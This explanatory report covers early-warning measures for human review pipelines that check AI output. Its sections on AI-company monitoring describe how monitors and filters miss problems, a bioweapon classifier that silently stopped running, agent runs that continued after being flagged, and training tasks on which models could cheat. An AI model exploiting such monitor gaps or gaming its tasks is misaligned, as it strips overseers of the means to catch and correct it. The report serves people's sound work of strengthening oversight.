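# Early-warning measures for human review of AI output: escalation, adjudication effort, planted defects and queue load

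## How a review pipeline works, and what early and late measures are

A review pipeline is the chain of checks between an AI system's output and its use. Organisations build one when their AI systems produce more than their staff can read. Software, often a second AI model, examines every item and picks out the few that a person ought to see. The rest go through without human review. This works as long as the software picks well and the people judge well, but either can get worse without anyone noticing. The inputs change, a new model version makes unfamiliar mistakes, and reviewers tire or fall behind. Engineers call such gradual change drift. The harm tends to be discovered through a complaint or an audit, by which time the pipeline may have been releasing faulty work for months.

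Four measures can give earlier warning: the share of items the software sends to people, the effort people spend on each one, the share of planted faults the pipeline catches, and how full the reviewers' queue is. The practice of monitoring safeguards instead of waiting for accidents comes in large part from the oil and chemical industries, where people have debated the value of such measures for two decades.

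### From AI output to release

When an AI coding agent writes a change to a company's software, for example, the change first goes through an automatic screen, which may consist of several checks in a row. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to run such agents, recommends exact rules for violations that can be defined exactly, then a model judge with a written rubric where context matters, and an agent judge only where the fault lies in a sequence of actions. If no check flags the change, it goes straight to release. If any check does, the screen escalates the change to a queue for a human reviewer.

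Adjudication is the reviewer's decision together with any second opinion. In Jarmak's scheme, one named person is responsible for it and must have the power to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow its scope or let it proceed. The item is then either released or sent back.

A fault can become an escaped defect in two ways. The screen may pass it, so that no person ever sees it, or the screen may flag it and the reviewer may let it through. More careful reviewing can prevent only the second. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a design for workflows in which several AI models cooperate, makes the same point about a pipeline whose second reviewer is a language model, where errors that the screen releases never enter the review branch. To find such errors, Jarmak wants people to check a sample of unflagged items as well as the flagged ones, and to include in that sample the kinds of case where the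 screen is likely to fail.

Such a pipeline can be used to review code. Jarmak cites a press report that the payments company Stripe puts more than 1,300 agent-written changes into production each week and still has people review them. In document processing, software reads figures off invoices or claim forms and sends the doubtful readings to a clerk. In content moderation, a classifier removes or passes most posts and sends the borderline ones to moderators. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems across 26 fields, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

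The smallest share of material reaches human reviewers at the AI companies, where monitors check the records of what the companies' own agents have done. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects the public figures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and further automatic filtering reduces these to about 50 that a person reads. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs are escalated.

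These pipelines also differ from code review because the agent has often acted before anyone looks. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In such cases the work has in effect been released before review, so rejecting it means stopping the agent and cleaning up.

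### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent inquiry under the former US Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, examined, among other things, how the company had measured its own safety. Before the accident BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained in pipes and tanks. Those rates were improving, and BP took this as a sign that its process risks were under control. The panel concluded that this reliance on injury rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence".

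The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) adds figures for the refinery in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. The site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 it had improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. But the yearly number of spills and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP was therefore collecting a relevant warning measure, but bonuses did not depend on it, and the managers who could have acted on it were watching other measures.

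Early and late measures are usually called leading and lagging indicators. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) traces the terms to economics, where a leading indicator changes direction before the economy does. In safety, a lagging indicator records events that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks, while a leading indicator measures the condition of the safeguards and should change before harm occurs.

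Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had turned this idea into a procedure the year before the panel reported. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, followed an investigation of incidents at another BP site, Grangemouth in Scotland. Its central method is "dual assurance", in which a company lists its main safeguards ("risk control systems" in HSE's terms) and gives each one a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator comes from routine checks that the critical activities are happening as they should. The lagging indicator records occasions when the safeguard failed to deliver its result, even if no one was hurt, as in a near miss.

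The guide's worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. For the safeguard "inspection and maintenance", one candidate leading indicator is the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs within specification when inspected. One candidate lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from failed hoses, valves, pipes or tanks. The pairing is based on the psychologist James Reason's picture of accidents, in which several layers of defence each have holes and disaster follows when the holes line up. A company that checks each layer separately may find the holes before they line up. A review pipeline has two such layers, the screen and the reviewers.

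Comparing leading indicators with results is also useful when the two don't match. If the leading indicators look bad and the results stay good, HSE suspects that the company is measuring something too far from the critical control, such as attendance at induction training rather than competence at a particular task. Good leading indicators with bad results suggest that a safeguard does not work. An example would be a review team that clears every item on time but keeps letting defects through.

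### Hopkins's objection

Hopkins admired both documents but thought that neither used "leading" and "lagging" with a consistent meaning. The Baker Panel had criticised BP for depending on lagging indicators. Hopkins argued that BP's injury rates were misleading because of the hazard they measured, not because of their timing. Most injuries come from falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with explosions. The panel itself recommended a new lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

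His complaint about HSG254 was that it classifies measures inconsistently. He found three kinds of measure in it. Activity measures record whether safety work took place, such as the proportion of alarm tests done on schedule. Test failures are faults found by that work, such as the proportion of alarms that failed when tested. Failures in use are alarms that did not sound when they were needed. HSE's formal definition makes test failures leading and failures in use lagging, and does not cover activity measures. Yet most of its examples treat activity measures as leading, and one of its lagging indicators includes test failures, because it counts alarms that fail "either in use or during testing".

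Hopkins thought that finding measures of how well the controls were functioning mattered more than whether people called them leading or lagging, and he did not think a better definition would help. He considered failures in use the best evidence, and the first thing to reduce, when they happen often enough to form a rate. When they are rare, he thought a company should measure something earlier in the process, going back only as far as it must to find something it can count. He trusted activity measures least, because a manager who has to train more people can, in good conscience, shorten the course, which raises the number trained but makes the training worse.

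The journal *Safety Science* devoted a special issue to replies. Reviewing it fifteen years later, Mazri found that some contributors defended the two terms but disagreed about what they meant, while others wanted to discuss something more pressing. He concludes that the distinction fails as a scientific classification because the same indicator can be leading for one user and lagging for another. He still credits HSE with a real advance, because pairing the two indicators for each safeguard lets people examine the link between them. It is hard to show that a maintenance check prevents a rare disaster, but much easier to show that it keeps one particular safeguard working. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper from the Institution of Chemical Engineers conference *Hazards 26*, is closer to Hopkins's order of preference. It treats near misses as the results of failed barriers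 and criticizes companies for undervaluing lagging indicators.

For a review pipeline, Hopkins's advice amounts to asking whether a number on a dashboard would change if the safeguard stopped working. "Leading" and "lagging" are still useful shorthand, as long as nobody treats the labels as evidence of how a measure behaves. Whether leading indicators actually move before accidents is a disputed empirical question.

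### The four early measures

The escalation fraction is the share of all items that the automatic screen sends to people. Adjudication effort is the human time and the number of opinions that go into each adjudicated item. The seeded-defect detection rate is the share of deliberately planted faults that a single stage or the whole pipeline catches. Queue utilisation is the hours of review work arriving in a period divided by the reviewer hours available in that period.

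Only the seeded-defect detection rate tests a safeguard directly. It belongs with Hopkins's test failures, such as an alarm that does not sound during a drill. The other three measures describe the conditions under which the safeguards operate, and a change in any of them can have more than one explanation. A falling escalation fraction may mean that the AI system has improved or that the screen no longer detects its mistakes. Longer adjudications may come from harder cases or from unclear instructions. However, an ordinary pipeline already logs most of the data needed for these three measures, so a manager can check them daily.

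Escaped defects, which show up as failures in use, would be better evidence, but no one can count them promptly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track something close to this, the proportion of AI-generated code and analyses that prove defective, broken down by how much human oversight each received. The paper ranks this as the most laborious of the oversight measures it recommends to companies, and notes that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

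### An invented pipeline

An invented pipeline shows how these quantities are related. It handles 10,000 items a week, of which 200 (2%) are defective. The screen flags 90% of the defective items and 4.3% of the sound ones, which comes to 180 defective and about 420 sound items, or about 600 in total. Reviewers have 125 hours a week between them, spend 10 minutes on each flagged item, and catch 90% of the defects they see. For simplicity, they never reject a sound item.

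| One week in the invented pipeline | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items arriving | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Released by the screen without human review | 20 | 9,379 | 9,399 |
| Escalated to reviewers | 180 | 421 | 601 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 162 | 0 | 162 |
| Released by reviewers | 18 | 421 | 439 |
| Released in total | 38 | 9,800 | 9,838 |

The number of escaped defects follows from four quantities. Of all defective items, the screen passes on to reviewers a share equal to its detection rate. Reviewers catch their own share of those. The pipeline as a whole therefore catches the product of the two rates, and everything else escapes:

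escaped defects = items × defect share × (1 − screen detection × reviewer detection)

With the invented numbers, this is 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 200 × 0.19 = 38 escaped defects a week. Although each stage catches 90% of the defects that reach it, together they catch only 81%, because a defect is stopped only if the screen flags it and a reviewer then catches it. Even with perfect reviewers, 20 defects a week would escape because the screen didn't flag them for review.

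The formula holds only under conditions that a real pipeline may not meet. Reviewer detection here means detection among the defects that the screen flagged. These may be more conspicuous, so the same reviewers might do worse on the defects that the screen missed. Reviewers must also get to every escalated item, and a rejection must stop the item. The last condition can fail. Jarmak describes building an approval queue for decisions that an agent was not allowed to take, then finding in an audit that some scripts carried on when a component was missing, so the system could record an approval step even though the action had bypassed the person.

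The escalation fraction starts at 6%, and adjudication effort starts at 10 minutes and one opinion per item. The seeded-defect detection rate starts at 90% for each stage and 81% for the whole pipeline, if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. The 600 escalated items take 100 hours, so queue utilisation starts at 100 ÷ 125, or 80%.

About 70% of the items in the invented pipeline's queue are sound, even though the screen flags fewer than one sound item in twenty. Jarmak explains the arithmetic with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which yields one false alarm in a hundred harmless actions and 10,000 in a million. When nearly all the items reaching the screen are sound, a small change in the share of sound items it flags can affect reviewers' workload more than a large change in the share of defective items it flags.

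### Why cost and coverage come late

Most organisations already report the cost and coverage of review. Coverage is the share of items that any check, automatic or human, has examined. In the invented pipeline, coverage is 100% because the screen checks every item, and the human part of the cost is 100 hours of staff time a week. Both figures help with budgeting and show that the checks took place, so there is a good case for reporting them beside the early measures. But they only measure work already done, not whether it caught anything.

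Suppose the screen in the invented pipeline drifts, and its detection of defective items falls from 90% to 70% while its treatment of sound items stays the same. It escalates 140 defective items instead of 180. Coverage is still 100%. Reviewers have about 94 hours of work instead of 100, so the cost goes down. Escaped defects rise from 38 to 200 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 74 a week. A manager who saw only cost and coverage would think the pipeline had become slightly more efficient. The escalation fraction would not help much either, since it falls only from 6% to 5.6%. Planted defects, if there were enough of them, would clearly show the screen's detection rate falling by 20 percentage points.

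Classifying coverage as a lagging indicator is debatable because HSE lists a similar measure, the percentage of inspections completed on schedule, among its leading indicators. Low coverage can be an early warning, since no check can stop an item that hasn't been examined. Once coverage is near 100%, though, it provides no further warning. Hopkins's distrust of activity measures then fully applies, because an item counts as covered even if a reviewer closes it five seconds after opening it.

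A manager also cannot rely on reviewers to notice that their checks have stopped working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their oversight, but they missed defects that produced no visible error because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. A report of cost and coverage would have shown the time they spent and the items they reviewed, but not the defects they missed.

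## The share of items sent to people (escalation fraction)

The escalation fraction is the easiest of the four early measures to collect, because the screen's log already records how many items were checked and how many were sent to a person. Managers have good reason to watch it, since it largely determines the reviewers' workload. For simple arithmetic reasons, it is much less useful as a warning that the pipeline has stopped catching defects.

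### The formula

The reviewers' queue is a mixture of defective items that the screen caught and sound items that it flagged by mistake. The size of each group depends on how common such items are and how often the screen flags them:

escalation fraction = defect share × screen detection + sound share × false-flag rate

The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the screen flags. In the invented pipeline, the formula gives an escalation fraction of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.043 = 0.018 + 0.042 = 0.060, or 6.0%.

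Because sound items outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1, a one-percentage-point change in the false-flag rate moves the escalation fraction 49 times as far as a one-point change in screen detection. A fall in detection from 90% to 70% lowers the fraction by only 0.4 points, although it nearly doubles the number of escaped defects. A drop that small could be mistaken for ordinary weekly variation. If the false-flag rate also rose from 4.3% to 4.7%, the fraction would barely change.

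A falling fraction can also be welcome because it means less work for reviewers. In the invented pipeline, three quite different changes would each bring it to 5.6%, while a fourth, much worse than the others, would leave it at 6.0%.

| One week in the invented pipeline | Escalation fraction | Flags upheld by reviewers | Defects among unescalated items | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.0% | 27% | 0.21% | 38 |
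| Screen detection falls to 70% | 5.6% | 22% | 0.64% | 74 |
| AI system improves, defect share falls to 1.5% | 5.6% | 22% | 0.16% | 29 |
| False-flag rate falls to 3.9% | 5.6% | 29% | 0.21% | 38 |
| 200 defects of a new kind appear, which the screen treats like sound items | 6.0% | 28% | 2.2% | 230 |

The new kind of defect might come from a model update that introduces a mistake the screen was not designed to find. The screen flags about 4.3% of the items with this defect, the same rate as for sound items, so the escalation fraction stays flat. Nearly all the new defects are released without human review, and the number of escaped defects rises sixfold.

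### Breakdowns and a random audit

The manager can remove some of this ambiguity by splitting the fraction by item type. Suppose the example pipeline handles 8,000 routine items and 2,000 complicated ones a week, and the screen escalates 4% of the routine items and 14% of the complicated ones. That makes 600 escalations, or 6% of all items. If the mix shifts to 7,000 routine and 3,000 complicated items, escalations rise to 700 and the fraction to 7%, although the screen treats each type exactly as before. A manager who saw only the overall fraction might look for a fault in the screen.

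Flags can also be broken down by reason, which helps show when one of the screen's checks has failed while the others keep working. If a check that normally accounts for 12 of the 600 weekly flags stops running, the total falls by 2%, which is easy to miss. In a table with one row per check, that check's row would drop from 12 to zero.

The share of flags upheld, meaning the proportion of escalated items that reviewers reject, starts at 27% in the invented pipeline. It rises when the screen makes fewer false flags, which helps to identify that cause. But it falls to 22% both when the screen gets worse and when the AI system gets better, because fewer defective items reach the reviewers in either case. It also rises slightly when the new kind of defect appears.

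The share of flags upheld also depends on the reviewers' judgement. If their detection rate fell from 90% to 70% and nothing else changed, the share would fall to 21%, and the screen would seem to have become too sensitive. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where automatic monitors flag suspect training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) and people decide what to do with them. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers in some cases dismissed flags as false positives when the environments really were flawed, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Tuning the monitors to produce fewer of these "false positives" would have made the problem worse. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

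Telling a weaker screen from a better AI system requires someone to check a random sample of the items that the screen did not escalate. In the table, defects make up 0.64% of unescalated items when detection has fallen to 70%, and 0.16% when the AI system has improved. Jarmak's advice to include cases where the screen is likely to fail is sensible for finding faults, but those results should be counted separately because they would inflate the estimated defect rate.

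How much a screen misses in practice is uncertain. In the tests of *Jev-LiteMAS*, an automatic screen that passes items or escalates them to a language model caught between 91% and 95% of the cases that researchers had deliberately corrupted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a much lower figure for errors that arose naturally. An AI annotator read 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent, tool or checker had flagged something wrong in only 31%. The sample excludes runs that succeeded because an error was flagged, and most of these systems had no dedicated screen of this kind. Even so, the gap between the two results is a reason not to assume that a screen's score on planted errors applies to natural ones.

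When defects are rare, a small random audit is good at finding large unknown problems but slow to measure moderate known ones. Checking 100 unescalated items a week in the invented pipeline would take nearly 17 of the 25 hours that reviewers have to spare. Assuming auditors catch 90% of the defects in the items they check, they would find about one every five weeks at the starting point. After the fall in screen detection, they would find somewhat more than one every two weeks, but would need a few months to be confident of the difference. They would find two defects of the new kind each week, and would probably recognise the pattern within the first fortnight.

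### Choosing the escalation threshold

Many screens score each item and escalate it when the score crosses a threshold. The escalation fraction is then partly a policy decision, because moving the threshold changes the fraction even when the AI system and the screen stay the same.

The theory behind such thresholds is called selective classification, and it predates modern AI by decades. C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer in 1970, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave the subject much of its modern form in 2010. The basic idea is to review an item when the expected loss from releasing it exceeds the cost of looking at it. Releasing an item with probability *p* of being defective costs *p* × *L* on average, where *L* is the loss from an escaped defect. Review costs an amount *k* but prevents only the share *r* of defects that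 reviewers catch. Review is therefore worthwhile when

*p* > *k* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Suppose an escaped defect in the invented pipeline takes five hours (300 minutes) to repair. A review takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of defects, so reviewers should see any item whose chance of being defective is above 10 ÷ (0.9 × 300), or 3.7%. If the repair took fifty hours, this threshold would fall to 0.37%, and many more items would qualify for review.

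In the literature on selective classification, "coverage" means the share of items accepted without review, which is one minus the escalation fraction. This usage can confuse people who run review pipelines, because high coverage means that people review few items. The invented pipeline has 94% coverage in this sense and 100% in the ordinary sense.

Every threshold trades missed defects against wasted reviews. Suppose a more cautious setting raised the invented screen's detection from 90% to 95% but also raised its false-flag rate from 4.3% to 8%. The escalation fraction would go from 6.0% to 9.7%. Reviewers would catch nine more defects a week and handle about 370 more items, or roughly 41 extra reviews for each extra defect caught. Reviewing all the escalated items would take 162 hours, more than the 125 available, so unread items would pile up. Whether the change is worth making depends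 on how much harm an escaped defect does. A screen that separated good items from bad more sharply would improve this trade-off at any threshold.

### How much review the error target requires

The quality of that separation can matter more than the AI system's accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output people would have to check to leave no more than 1% of it wrong. It used six document tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. Four AI models performed each task three times in each of three set-ups, producing 5,093 scored pieces of output.

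In the plain set-up, the tool only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite the passage supporting each answer and state how confident it was. In the third, it then checked its work against the source and corrected it. A reviewer would check the least confident answers first and stop at a threshold. Ahuja chose that threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, as a company would if it calibrated on a pilot before going live. For comparison, he calculated the smallest amount of review that would have sufficed if the errors had been known in advance.

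| Set-up | Review required | Review required with hindsight | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Citations and stated confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, with self-checking | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool needed full review because it gave the reviewer no basis for skipping anything. This is true almost by definition, and it also explains the perfect record in the last column. Asking for citations and confidence halved the review work, although average accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8% against 96.2% for the plain tool. Reviewers could skip half the output because the confidence figures gave some indication of where the mistakes were.

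Self-checking reduced the share of items sent to review by a further five points, from 49% to 44%, but almost doubled the running time, from 11.9 to 22.1 seconds. It held the error limit in one fewer configuration, which is too small a difference to mean much. But its thresholds sent fewer items to review than the minimum allowed by the hindsight calculation, so some of them were evidently too lenient. The reduction would look good in a monthly report, but a lower escalation fraction is an improvement only if the error limit still holds.

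Ahuja warns that hindsight understates the review burden by a factor of about 2.7, but that ratio comes only from the plain set-up, where the two figures are 37.5% and 100%. With citations and confidence, they are 40% and 49%, a factor of about 1.2. The warning still applies to any vendor's claim about review savings, because a threshold fitted to errors already found will look better than it performs on new work. The halving of the review burden may also not carry over to messier material. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong.

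A larger comparison, by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, shows the same effect in two AI systems of almost equal accuracy. The team, mostly at Scale AI, gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, for example whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence figure. Anything below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the researchers assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

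reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers set a reliability target of 76%, chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the rest. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. The formula shows that this difference came from the cases accepted without review, where Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 78%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better predictor of its own mistakes. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence predicted mistakes had almost no correlation with accuracy.

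The formula also implies that if reviewers are right 90% of the time, none of these systems can exceed 90% reliability, whatever the threshold and however many cases go to people. The 90% is an assumption, because no clinician reviewed the cases in this study. Sonnet 5's threshold would still have met the target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would have required about 81%.

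The exact percentages call for some caution. Both systems overshot the target on the test cases, reaching about 86% and 83%, partly because the researchers had built in a safety margin. Systems also differ in how finely they state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values in the experiment, and no threshold short of full review satisfied the selection rule. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had a better confidence signal, but it needed people to review 62% of items, compared with 34% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore prefer to compare systems over a range of targets.

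In a pipeline that escalates items by stated confidence, the fraction can also change suddenly when the model is updated. The new version may be just as accurate as the old one but output confidence values in different increments, so that many items cross the threshold at once. The manager would have to recalibrate the threshold before drawing conclusions from the new fraction.

### Published figures from AI companies

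In these studies, people would have to review between about a fifth and all of the output to meet the target. The companies that monitor their own AI agents escalate a share thousands of times smaller. Their published figures are hard to compare, mainly because the denominators differ.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams, and that none reached the highest level. Pistillo and colleagues infer an escalation fraction between 0.001% (a thousand in a hundred million) and 0.01% (a thousand in ten million). Many of the thousand came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, so the fraction for ordinary work would be lower, by an amount OpenAI has not made public. For the same reason, an organisation that plants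 test cases should count them separately.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with problems that employees had reported through other channels, and found that the monitor had caught all of them. This is a useful check on missed cases, but weaker than a random audit, because employees report what they notice, and those problems may also be the easiest for a monitor to detect.

Anthropic's roughly 100,000 flags and 50 human reviews a week also need to be compared with the total number of transcripts. At one or two flags per thousand transcripts, that total must be between 50 and 100 million a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate a human review rate of 0.00005% to 0.0001%, or at most one transcript in a million, and note that the figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's report by ai.rud.is,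 states that the monitors examined one category of agent traffic in full and sampled others, in one case at 0.2%. A flag rate calculated on sampled traffic has to be scaled up before it can be compared with a company-wide count.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the automatic filters between flagging and human review cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but also removed true positives, in two cases more than half of them. In the escalation formula, the screen's detection rate is the product of the rates for each stage. If a first monitor caught 90% of problems and a filter kept half of those, only 45% of problems would reach human reviewers. Counting the flags from the first stage would not reveal this loss.

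The 50 may also reflect reviewers' capacity more than the number of problems. The filters select the most concerning cases for researchers to review. If a team always reads the top 50, its escalation count will stay at 50 regardless of how many problems occur or how serious they are, so the count no longer works as a warning measure. The number of flags before the cut, or the severity of the fiftieth case, would be more informative.

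Fractions also vary greatly within one company. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic overhauled its training environments, after producing new ones faster than it could vet them. During the overhaul, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems such as broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat. Neither that 10% nor the one in a million for agent transcripts is evidence of good or bad monitoring on its own. An escalation fraction is best compared with past values from the same pipeline, provided the threshold, the mix of items and the definition of an escalation have not changed.

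### Eleven months without a flag

Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed that an important automatic screen had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. The screen uses small classifiers meant to block any conversation in which the models might help someone build a biological weapon. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with this protection, until April 2026.

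The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have reliably kept out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

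The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers received no flags, and anyone looking for suspicious conversations later had to go back to the raw transcripts. In its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

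After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people wrote on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to obtain dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other problems of this kind exist undetected.

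The 1,197 transcripts from the later search average about 25 a week over eleven months, which gives a rough idea of how many flags a working screen might have produced. The original classifiers were different and might have flagged more or fewer, but a working screen would certainly have flagged some, because testers were deliberately entering dangerous requests. A weekly count for these platforms would have shown zero instead of a small, steady number of flags, and anyone who compared it with the testers' schedule would have known that something was wrong.

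Such a zero is easy to overlook because a company that screens for bioweapons requests hopes to find none. A company-wide total would also have hidden the missing flags, since the other platforms went on producing theirs. An alarm for unexpected zeros therefore has to work separately for each route by which output reaches users, and for each check on that route. In the invented pipeline, a check that usually raises five flags a week would by chance raise none in less than one week in a hundred. One such week is enough reason for a named person to find out whether the check is still running.

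The report should also show how many items each check examined, next to the number it flagged. Zero flags might be good news if the check examined 100,000 items, but if it examined none, the check is off. The number of items that should have been examined has to come from a source other than the check's own log, such as billing records or the delivery system. In Anthropic's case, the same setting disabled both the safeguard and its log, so the log alone could not have revealed the fault. An alarm would not have helped either unless someone had first added the contractor platforms to the list of places to watch.

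Watching for silence is too slow for checks that rarely raise a flag. A check that normally raises one flag a month would have to stay silent for about five months before the silence was as suspicious as that one quiet week. An operator can find out the same day whether the check still works by submitting a known bad item through the same route as other items.

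## The effort each decision takes (adjudication effort)

The escalation fraction measures the share of items that reach reviewers, not how carefully reviewers examine them. If reviewers in the invented pipeline started taking 7 minutes per item instead of 10, the cost of review would fall by 30%, but the escalation fraction and coverage would not change. The reviewers might have become more skilled or stopped reading the items. A record of their effort can help a manager find out which, if it includes more than the time spent.

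### What to record

The useful facts about each decision are the active minutes spent, the evidence the reviewer opened, the number of opinions, whether those opinions agreed, and whether anyone later reversed the decision. Review software can log the minutes, the evidence and the number of opinions. Measuring disagreement requires a second reviewer to judge a random sample of items without seeing the first verdict. Reversals come from audits and complaints, sometimes months later, so they are a lagging indicator, but linking them to the original decisions shows whether quick decisions were reversed more often.

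The log of which evidence a reviewer opened is easy to neglect. When an AI agent has done the work, the decisive evidence is often far from the final result. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before any symptom appeared. In 88% of the cases where the record contained evidence against the error, no agent acted on it. That finding concerns AI agents, but a human reviewer who opens only the last page of the record will also miss such evidence.

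### Idle time, the median and the tails

A timer that runs from opening an item to closing it also counts breaks. Stopping the clock whenever the reviewer stops typing would discard much of the real work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, logged the keyboards of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. When people found and fixed a hidden defect, they had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. It is safer to stop the clock only when the screen locks or when the software has recorded no activity of any kind for, say, five minutes. The rule should then stay the same so that figures are comparable from month to month.

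Some idle time will get through anyway and distort the mean. Suppose reviewers in the invented pipeline spend 7 minutes on 95% of items and leave the other 5% open over a break, so each of those shows 67 minutes. The mean is still 10 minutes, but the median has dropped to 7.

The median can mislead too. If reviewers closed 30% of items after one minute and spent almost 14 minutes on each of the rest, the mean would again be 10 minutes and the median would rise to nearly 14. Neither figure would show that reviewers were rushing through nearly a third of the queue. A report should therefore include the share of items closed quickly, for example in under two minutes. It should also include the time taken by the slowest tenth, which are often items for which the instructions give no clear answer.

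The mean remains the right figure for planning staff, because total hours equal the number of items times the mean. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can matter, using 246 programming tasks from a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI tools made the developers 19% slower by the geometric mean, which reflects the typical task, and 24% slower by total hours, which give long tasks more weight.

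### How detection depends on time

Lijo's paper also offers a simple model of checking, borrowed from the search theory of the 1940s. If an item contains a defect, the chance that a reviewer finds it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The formula assumes that the reviewer looks steadily without knowing where the defect might be. Each extra minute then finds the same proportion of the defects not yet found.

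Reviewers in the invented pipeline catch 90% of defects in 10 minutes, which implies a κ of about 4.3 minutes. At that value, every three minutes taken off a review doubles the share of defects missed, from 10% at 10 minutes to 20% at 7 and 40% at 4. Cutting reviews from 10 minutes to 7 therefore lowers reviewer detection from 90% to 80% and raises escaped defects from 38 to 56 a week (200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)). The team saves 30 hours of review, but if each escaped defect takes five hours to repair, as in the earlier threshold example, repairing the 18 additional ones takes 90 hours.

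Longer reviews bring diminishing returns. Lengthening reviews from 10 minutes to 13 would also take 30 hours, but it would prevent only nine escaped defects, saving 45 hours of repairs. That would still be worthwhile if the team had the time, but it has only 25 hours to spare.

The model also suggests why conscientious reviewers might review too quickly. Someone who weighs review time against the harm from a missed defect should look longer when defects are more common. With the invented pipeline's κ, halving the defect rate justifies cutting three minutes from a review. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the rate has halved will make the same cut and miss twice as many defects. Lijo calculates that overrating the AI system by a factor of ten wastes nearly five times as much time, including later repairs, as underrating it by the same factor.

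Real reviewers do not search at random, and a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a defect will not find it, however long they look. The exact numbers are therefore less reliable than the general pattern. When Lijo replaced the formula with other detection curves, over-trust made the work both faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and slower or better in none.

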